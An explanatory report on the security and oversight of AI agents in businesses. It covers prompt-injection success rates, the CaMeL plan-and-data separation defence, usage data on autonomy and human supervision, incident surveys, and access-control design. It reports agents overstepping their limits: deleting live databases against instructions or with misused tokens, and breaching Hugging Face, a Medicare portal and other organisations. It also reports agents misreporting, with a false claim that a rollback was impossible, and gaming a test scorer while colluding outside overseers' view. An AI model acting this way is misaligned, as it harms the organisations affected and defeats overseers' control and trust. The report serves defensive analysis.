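When Anthropic published the browser results for Opus 4.5, it described even a 1% attack rate as "meaningful risk". If the shop's agent reads 4,000 messages a day and one in 1,000 contains a competent attack, it will face about 1,460 attacks a year. Roughly three will work at a success rate of 0.2%, and about 45 at 3.1%. Most real attacks are probably cruder than those in the tests, so the true numbers could be much lower, but the shop may not notice the attacks that succeed.

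The calculation also treats every attack as new, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can also put the text on a public web page or in a shared document, where any agent might read it, without choosing a victim. A low success rate makes a working attack harder to find but offers much less protection once someone has found one.

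According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on the model to recognise an attack. They assume it will sometimes be fooled and design the agent to limit the harm.

### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others introduced in 2025, separates the part of an agent that makes plans from the part that reads untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model extracts information from outside content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

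Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the delivery address in a customer's latest email and send it to the courier. The privileged model might write this plan before anyone opens the email:

1. Fetch the customer's latest email and call it `message`.
2. Have the quarantined model find the delivery address in `message`, and call the result `address`.
3. Send `address` to the courier.

If the email also contains hidden instructions to steal the supplier contracts, they may fully mislead the quarantined model. But that model has no tools to search the files or send anything, and the plan includes no step for doing so. At worst, it can return the wrong address, and a kettle might be delivered to a thief.

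Separating the models does not protect a plan that gets its recipient from the email. If the employee asks the agent to send a contract to the address in the customer's message, an attacker can redirect the contract by changing the address, without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the contract, it checks the labels against the company's rules. If the rules allow contracts to go only to recipients from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the message.

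The same rule would block the customer's real address, because it also came from an email. The company must then refuse a legitimate request, ask a person to approve it or relax the rule. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. The original researchers found that agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks they could otherwise do may be acceptable for agents that handle payments but not for those that sort newsletters.

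CaMeL can block some attacks that a sandbox would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email. A sandbox cannot distinguish a legitimate message from a plausible one containing stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the data came from. Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, also tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

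CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it may detect that a plan breaks the rules only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before the agent uses any tools. For instance, if a plan would disconnect a computer without the required approval, the check can return the faulty sequence to the model for correction. The check simplifies loops to cover every possible path, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

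None of these designs can ensure that untrusted content is true. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing that contains instructions to recommend that hotel. An agent can keep to its plan, use only permitted tools and still give the user bad advice. In the shop, a customer can lie about a cracked kettle without hiding any instructions.

CaMeL suits the refund agent fairly well, because most refunds follow a similar plan and the shop can require the money to go back to the original card. The plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, such as a courier's record that shows no damage. But the model must write those branches before reading the complaint, so the agent loses some of its ability to handle unexpected problems.

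## What usage data and surveys show

Experiments don't show how often agents doing ordinary work meet situations that tempt or mislead them, or whether anyone is watching when they do. Model developers hold some of the best evidence on this, because an agent sends a prompt to the model at each step of its work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries of what they saw.

### A million tool calls

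Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is the company's public interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on its Claude models. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. It could see the instructions and conversation leading up to each call but could not reliably link separate requests into one job, so the sample shows single actions from many kinds of business. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions and see complete jobs, though people overwhelmingly use the product for programming.

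Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them. For each tool call, Claude judged the field of work, whether a person seemed to be involved and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers set no rigid criteria for these scores, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging a single action.

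Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

At that rate, a million tool calls include 8,000 irreversible actions, about as many as the sample contained. Most of them may be trivial. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The shop could not recall an email confirming the kettle refund or one with the supplier contracts attached, and both would count equally toward the 0.8%, although the second could do more harm.

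The figure is also a share of calls rather than jobs. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one, but they are probably clustered. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times without doing anything permanent, whereas one of the four calls in the kettle refund is an email, which can't be unsent. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a programming job with 300 calls has 75 times as much weight as the refund. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each contributed no more than a few percent, so the average is a poor guide to how often an agent handling refunds takes irreversible actions.

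For a business, the overlap between these shares matters more than any one of them. The post gives the shares separately, so the number of irreversible actions without a person involved could be anywhere from zero to 8,000 per million calls. It would be about 2,160 if the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement were as likely as the others to be irreversible.

Claude's rating errors probably make human involvement look more common than it is. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see.

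Most actions scored low for risk. Among the riskiest groups of similar actions, planting hidden code to steal access keys averaged 6.0 out of 10, moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. The analysis leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but also excludes the rare uses that matter most to an argument about catastrophe. Examining single calls also cannot reveal the dangerous combinations that Parisel describes, in which each agent's action looks harmless on its own.

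The sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. It predates Claude Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July test.

### How long agents run and who watches them

Anthropic measured the length of each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. This length rose steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

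People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

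This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Programmers can test code before releasing it, whereas an accounts clerk may have to redo much of an agent's work to check it.

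People supervised agents less on difficult work. On the public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude Code made up for some of this by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### More delegation in 2026

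Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a later and longer period but does not update the tool-call shares. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt set off around ten actions. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. The average session may therefore have become riskier even if the agents made fewer mistakes, because a bad deployment may reach customers at once, whereas a colleague can review a bad edit first.

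Users were also dropping permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they did see, but that rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read them. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check by default on several subscription plans, so the approval habits in its February study partly reflect an older version of the product.

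OpenAI's data shows the same trend toward larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those times from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The paper also found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, 17.3% of those with business accounts had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts.

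About two-thirds of business users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during a week in June, whereas 28.6% of OpenAI's own workers ran at least five at once at some point. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Few companies work like this, and OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of its models, but Johnston and colleagues think other companies may come to use agents this way once agents are easier to adopt.

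The researchers who studied how people use Codex all worked for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors. They measured output, task length, reusable instructions, running time and the number of agents at work. These measures show that people hand over more work, but they do not show whether the agents have suitable limits.

### What developers disclose about safety

A company choosing an agent may find that its developer has published little about those limits. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an updated edition of the catalogue, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries for those eight, 135 were empty.

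| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat and coding agents | 12 | 44% |

Developers of 25 of the agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. According to the website of *The AI Agent Index*, 13 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent for only four of them.

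A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing, and business vendors may share results privately with customers. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents and correspondence, and did not test the agents themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The business platforms may disclose the least partly because their customers build the final product. An employee might set up an agent at level 1 or 2, helping to choose each step, and then have it run at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. Customers can use the agents in ways HubSpot cannot foresee, without being able to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 13 business platforms described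 optional guardrails but no sandbox.

Almost all of the 30 agents in the index relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This supports the concern that one fault could affect many firms, though nine agents explicitly let customers choose between suppliers. The index covers products, not the firms using them, so it cannot show how many firms share a model.

### Using AI, piloting agents and scaling agents

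Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys ask different people about different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. That figure counts small and large firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. Surveys of workers rather than firms give a still higher number. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

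These figures cover many kinds of AI, so a florist who writes adverts with a chatbot and a bank with payment agents both count as users. They are also hard to compare with earlier figures because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. McKinsey included questions about agents, which it defined as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

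| What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Respondents whose organisation uses AI | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Piloting agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | about 17% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Piloting agents, smaller organisations | about 18% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Scaling agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
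| Scaling agents, smaller organisations | 22% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The 89% is so much higher than the official figure partly because McKinsey's survey overrepresents large organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and few American businesses are close to that size.

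Among the large organisations, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share with no agents fell only from about 30% to 27%. Most of the growth seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents. An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one function, so a company whose agents sort IT requests is counted the same way as one whose agents pay suppliers. The share scaling agents in any single function is well below 40%. Across all respondents, it was 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

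McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. Staufer and colleagues cite its 2025 survey and warn that such estimates and reports are "prone to conflicts of interest and hype". The 2026 results include an unfavorable finding for AI, though. Only 37% of respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

### Surveys of "agent incidents"

Companies that sell protection for agents run surveys, and may report that a large share of firms have had an "agent incident". Such a figure can be badly misleading even if every respondent answers honestly.

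A survey's headline figure depends first on who replies. Suppose a seller surveys 1,000 firms, of which 100 have had an incident with an AI agent. If half of those 100 firms reply but only a tenth of the others do, the seller hears from 140 firms, of which 50 report an incident. The headline figure is then 36%, although the true figure is 10%. A seller that surveys its own customers, or people at a security conference, could easily get this result.

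Survey results depend just as much on the definition of "incident", which might cover both a stolen database and an agent that opened a file it did not need. Asking whether a firm has ever had an incident also ignores how much work its agents do. If a refund agent has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a minor incident on each task and handles 100,000 tasks a year, about 86% of firms using such an agent would have at least one incident in a year. A survey could then report an alarming share of firms with incidents even though the agent handles almost every task without one.

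Anthropic's evidence for its new automated check is more careful than a typical poll but needs the same scrutiny. The company reports that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions using the check. Both figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary sessions. A model graded the harm, and users who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was explaining why customers should accept the new default.

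A company that sells security software has a similar interest in how it words its survey questions and which answers it publishes. Surveys can also understate the problem, because a firm that never noticed its agent sending supplier contracts to a stranger would truthfully report no incidents.

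## What documented incidents show

Reports on individual cases can provide details that surveys of incidents mostly leave out, such as what an agent was doing when it caused harm, what access it had and whether anyone could repair the damage. Agents in commercial products have deleted customers' data using permissions the customers had given them. During AI developers' own tests and training, agents have broken into other organisations' computers. The developers' cases are weaker evidence about ordinary products, because those agents often ran without safeguards that customers get.

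### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

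The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, so the agent's permissions still covered the live database. Replit did not yet separate development data from live data by default. Lemkin wrote that the agent told him nobody could restore the records. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate the two kinds of data automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

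### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates its loss to 24 April 2026. The company was using a coding agent from Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Two accounts cover most of what happened: Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by an employee of Railway, which hosted the database. Together they give this chain:

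1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and could not continue.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It used a Railway token that it found on the user's computer. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains.
4. The token gave access to everything in the account, including live data.
5. Railway's website would have held the deletion for 48 hours, but the older software route that the agent used carried it out at once.
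6. The volume contained the live database, and its backups disappeared from view along with it.

The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours. Crane initially said that PocketOS had lost three months of reservations and its new customer sign-ups.

That early estimate was wrong. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery the day after his original post, saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back with "all their data". Crane would have had reason to complain if records were still missing, so his agreement with Railway is good evidence of a full or nearly full recovery. The harm was the 30 hours of disruption, which affected PocketOS's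 customers as well as PocketOS.

Railway could restore the database because it kept separate copies elsewhere for disasters such as a data centre fire. Another customer later asked for the same help after accidentally deleting data inside a database. A reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that the PocketOS case was different because its agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for volume deletions. If the agent had emptied the database but left the volume in place, PocketOS might not have got its data back.

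### The agent's "confession"

When Crane confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its instructions. Many headlines presented the reply as a confession.

A language model asked to explain an earlier action has no reliable way to look up what caused it. It produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which in this case included an angry customer's account of what had gone wrong. The guess about staging may well be what happened, but the reply adds little evidence for it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution.

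Replit's agent gives a further reason for caution about agents' accounts of their own actions. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but it also told him, wrongly, that rollback was impossible. The delete request at PocketOS is much better evidence than such an account, because Railway received the request and could identify the token sent with it.

### Bad behaviour or bad access controls

Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", but he also said it had a token with full permissions and used an old route that lacked the usual delay. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway.

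The agent misbehaved by an employer's standards. It used a credential meant for another job to carry out a destructive deletion that nobody had requested. The deletion was unauthorised, even though the agent's permissions allowed it. A competent contractor would probably have asked before using the credential.

Better access controls would have prevented the damage even if the agent had made the same choice. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. A 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion. Railway offered narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design made the broadest kind too easy to create. A careless employee or a faulty script with the agent's token could have caused the same loss, since Railway's system handled the agent's request like any other.

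The failure of access controls is the better explanation for the size of the harm, but it does not explain why the agent attempted the deletion. Companies also cannot expect to find every forgotten token before an agent does. Railway had an interest in presenting the incident as a problem its products could solve. Abdelwahab recommends a connection with a fixed set of tools and says "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" when using it, but an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

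### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw against a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff had spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

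OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they shared an internal service for installing software. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

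According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. They gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker. In the process, they used a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud-computing company, and an account at another company that OpenAI does not name.

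The attack mostly ended early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know which. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

On 19 July, agents in separate runs gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems. Stuart Russell was probably referring to this when he said agents had taken over much of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

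### Missed warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before July. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. These are the main alerts in OpenAI's account.

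| Date | What OpenAI noticed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were probing its internal network and leaving messages for one another | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents had overloaded the shared service and taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and made repairs; testing resumed on 7 July |
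| 19 July | There was unusual activity in research accounts | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages in early July. The repairs closed one weakness, and agents soon found another.

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and had not used its product instructions or its automated review of risky actions. In preliminary tests after the breach, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. It also found that the automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

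These results are a good reason not to treat the breach as a forecast for office software. But they come from the company whose safeguards were in question. METR did not investigate them, though it thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The breach is more troubling as evidence for the argument about misaligned agents with privileged access, because it happened inside an AI developer.

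### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked using the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI attributes the breach to reward hacking, which is specification gaming in pursuit of a score. It says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR agrees that the agents were cheating but thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

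The agents had found a way to work out the flags within hours of making contact. They did not simply submit them because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

The disagreement affects what a developer should do next. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if agents were trying to find them, but it would do much less about agents that already had the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer.

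Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to raise its own score.

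OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It had trained models to work together through an approved tool, and some learned to use improvised channels as well. It also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface did not allow this. The agent took control of more of its computer, changed the time and received a reward.

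Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lack of malice is less reassuring than it sounds, because theories of misalignment do not require malice and Hugging Face had to deal with the stolen credentials whatever the agents wanted them for.

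The evidence about motive has limits too. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous records, although Sol was one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that Sol had given a misleading picture. OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

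### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a single OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine, as OpenAI had asked it to do. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes the research as part of training, while TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* calls it an internal evaluation.

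Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance programme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public files.

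OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. Officials said the site held combined statistics rather than individual records.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the website had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions without a password. When the site refused the agent's request for some of the data, the agent tried to get around the refusal. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed the flaw on 15 September. A criminal could also have found and used it before then.

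OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay. It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the message to an email address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. An OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament in October, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

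The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case may be more relevant to business software. Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything, even in a simulation, and many companies would give an agent a similar research task.

### Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

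The boundary was missing partly because the tests had configuration errors. The UK AI Security Institute's tests that July had a similar weakness. An agent told to attack a practice network may do real harm if its operators have not properly separated that network from the internet. A refund agent has no such task, so these breaches are better evidence of how developers run dangerous tests than of how office products behave.

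### Why cases do not give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times something could have gone wrong as well as how many times it did. Nobody knows how many Cursor agents ran into a credential problem in April 2026 and asked for help. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but a founder whose agent behaved sensibly would have had no incident to report.

Even the unusually detailed records of the Hugging Face breach don't provide a useful general rate of attacks by agents. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part, or a few percent at most. Among agents already active on the message board, the share was over 90%. The agents also influenced one another, so their attacks are closer to one very large event than to 700 separate ones.

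OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". These figures don't give a reliable breach rate, because most of those runs probably gave the agent no chance to break into a government website, and the review may have missed other breaches.

Companies also decide much of what the public learns about incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they decided for themselves whether to notify victims. Both said they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

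### Collections of incidents

Public databases make individual cases easier to find, but their entries can be out of date. The OECD's AI-generated entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still records "significant data loss" at PocketOS. A total of losses based on such entries would include data that the company later recovered.

Security and software companies have made their own collections of incidents. Cyera, which sells data-security software, has gathered 188 cases. These can illustrate how agents fail, but the total depends on where Cyera looked and what it counted as a case. A longer search might find more cases even if agents had not become more dangerous. Counting PocketOS and Hugging Face together would also hide the difference between a customer's product and a developer's experiment.

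StackGen, which sells software for managing computer infrastructure, reports nine destructive cases among more than 109,000 incidents, or about one in 12,000. This is a share of incidents, not tasks, so a customer cannot use it to estimate how likely an agent is to destroy something. Logging more trivial faults would lower the share even if the number of destructive cases stayed the same.

Nine is also a small number to generalise from. Even if the sample were representative and the cases independent, chance alone would give a plausible range of about 4 to 17 cases, or one in 26,000 incidents to one in 6,400. The sample is unlikely to be representative of all companies that use agents, because a software vendor sees only some of them.

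Mandatory reporting would produce a more complete count of serious cases. Australia's government accepted it in November as part of a review of the Medicare breach. Calculating a rate would also require developers to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, with what access and under which safeguards.

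## Limits on access: permissions, credentials and isolation

A company can limit what its agent can access, even though it can't predict every mistake the agent will make. OpenAI's guide for corporate security staff describes such limits in detail, and its example of an agent that pays invoices shows why they are hard to set.

### The renewal that the payment tool would accept

In that example, the payment tool would let the agent renew a document-signing subscription, but OpenAI puts renewal outside the agent's task because renewing means signing a contract.

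Suppose the renewal costs $1,200 now and commits the company to three years, with another $2,400 due later. A $5,000 limit on payments would apply only to the $1,200. Lowering the limit to $1,000 would stop the renewal, but also many ordinary invoices. The company would do better to have its payment system reject any payment that doesn't match an approved purchase order. Ordinary invoices would still go through, while new commitments would usually be stopped because they have no purchase order. This fails if someone has left last year's order open, since the renewal could match it.

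OpenAI suggests three measures for judging how much damage an agent could do:

- The reachable surface covers which data and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible once the company's controls are working.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

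Here they are for an invoice agent that makes 100 payments a week, which a supervisor reviews on Fridays. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Only a $5,000 limit per payment | With further limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The whole accounts mailbox, every vendor's records, email to anyone, payments to any approved vendor | Incoming invoices, records of the vendor being paid, payments against open purchase orders |
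| Effective blast radius | Leaked bank details, unwanted contracts and wrong payments | Wrong payments against real purchase orders |
| Maximum completed effect | $500,000 in payments by Friday, or a contract lasting years | $20,000 in payments, after which the system waits for a supervisor |

A $5,000 limit on each payment doesn't limit the total an agent can spend across many payments. The total that triggers a review matters more, but many companies probably set only the limit on each payment because their software was built for clerks, who work more slowly.

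### Identity and temporary credentials

If an agent logs in as an accounts clerk, it can open everything the clerk can, and any bills it pays will be recorded as paid by the clerk. OpenAI therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it is working for but separate from that person's login. Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice and adds that each agent should have a named owner and an explicit purpose.

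The agent also needs credentials. In OpenAI's design, these come from the task:

1. An employee asks the agent to process Tuesday's invoices. The company's system creates a task token, which records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the work permits.
2. The harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, such as submitting payments.
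3. The payment system checks that credential when the agent submits a payment.
4. The credential expires when the task ends.

OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the model's context window. A model can't reveal a password that never appeared in its prompt. However, an agent that can search a computer may find other credentials there, as the one at PocketOS did.

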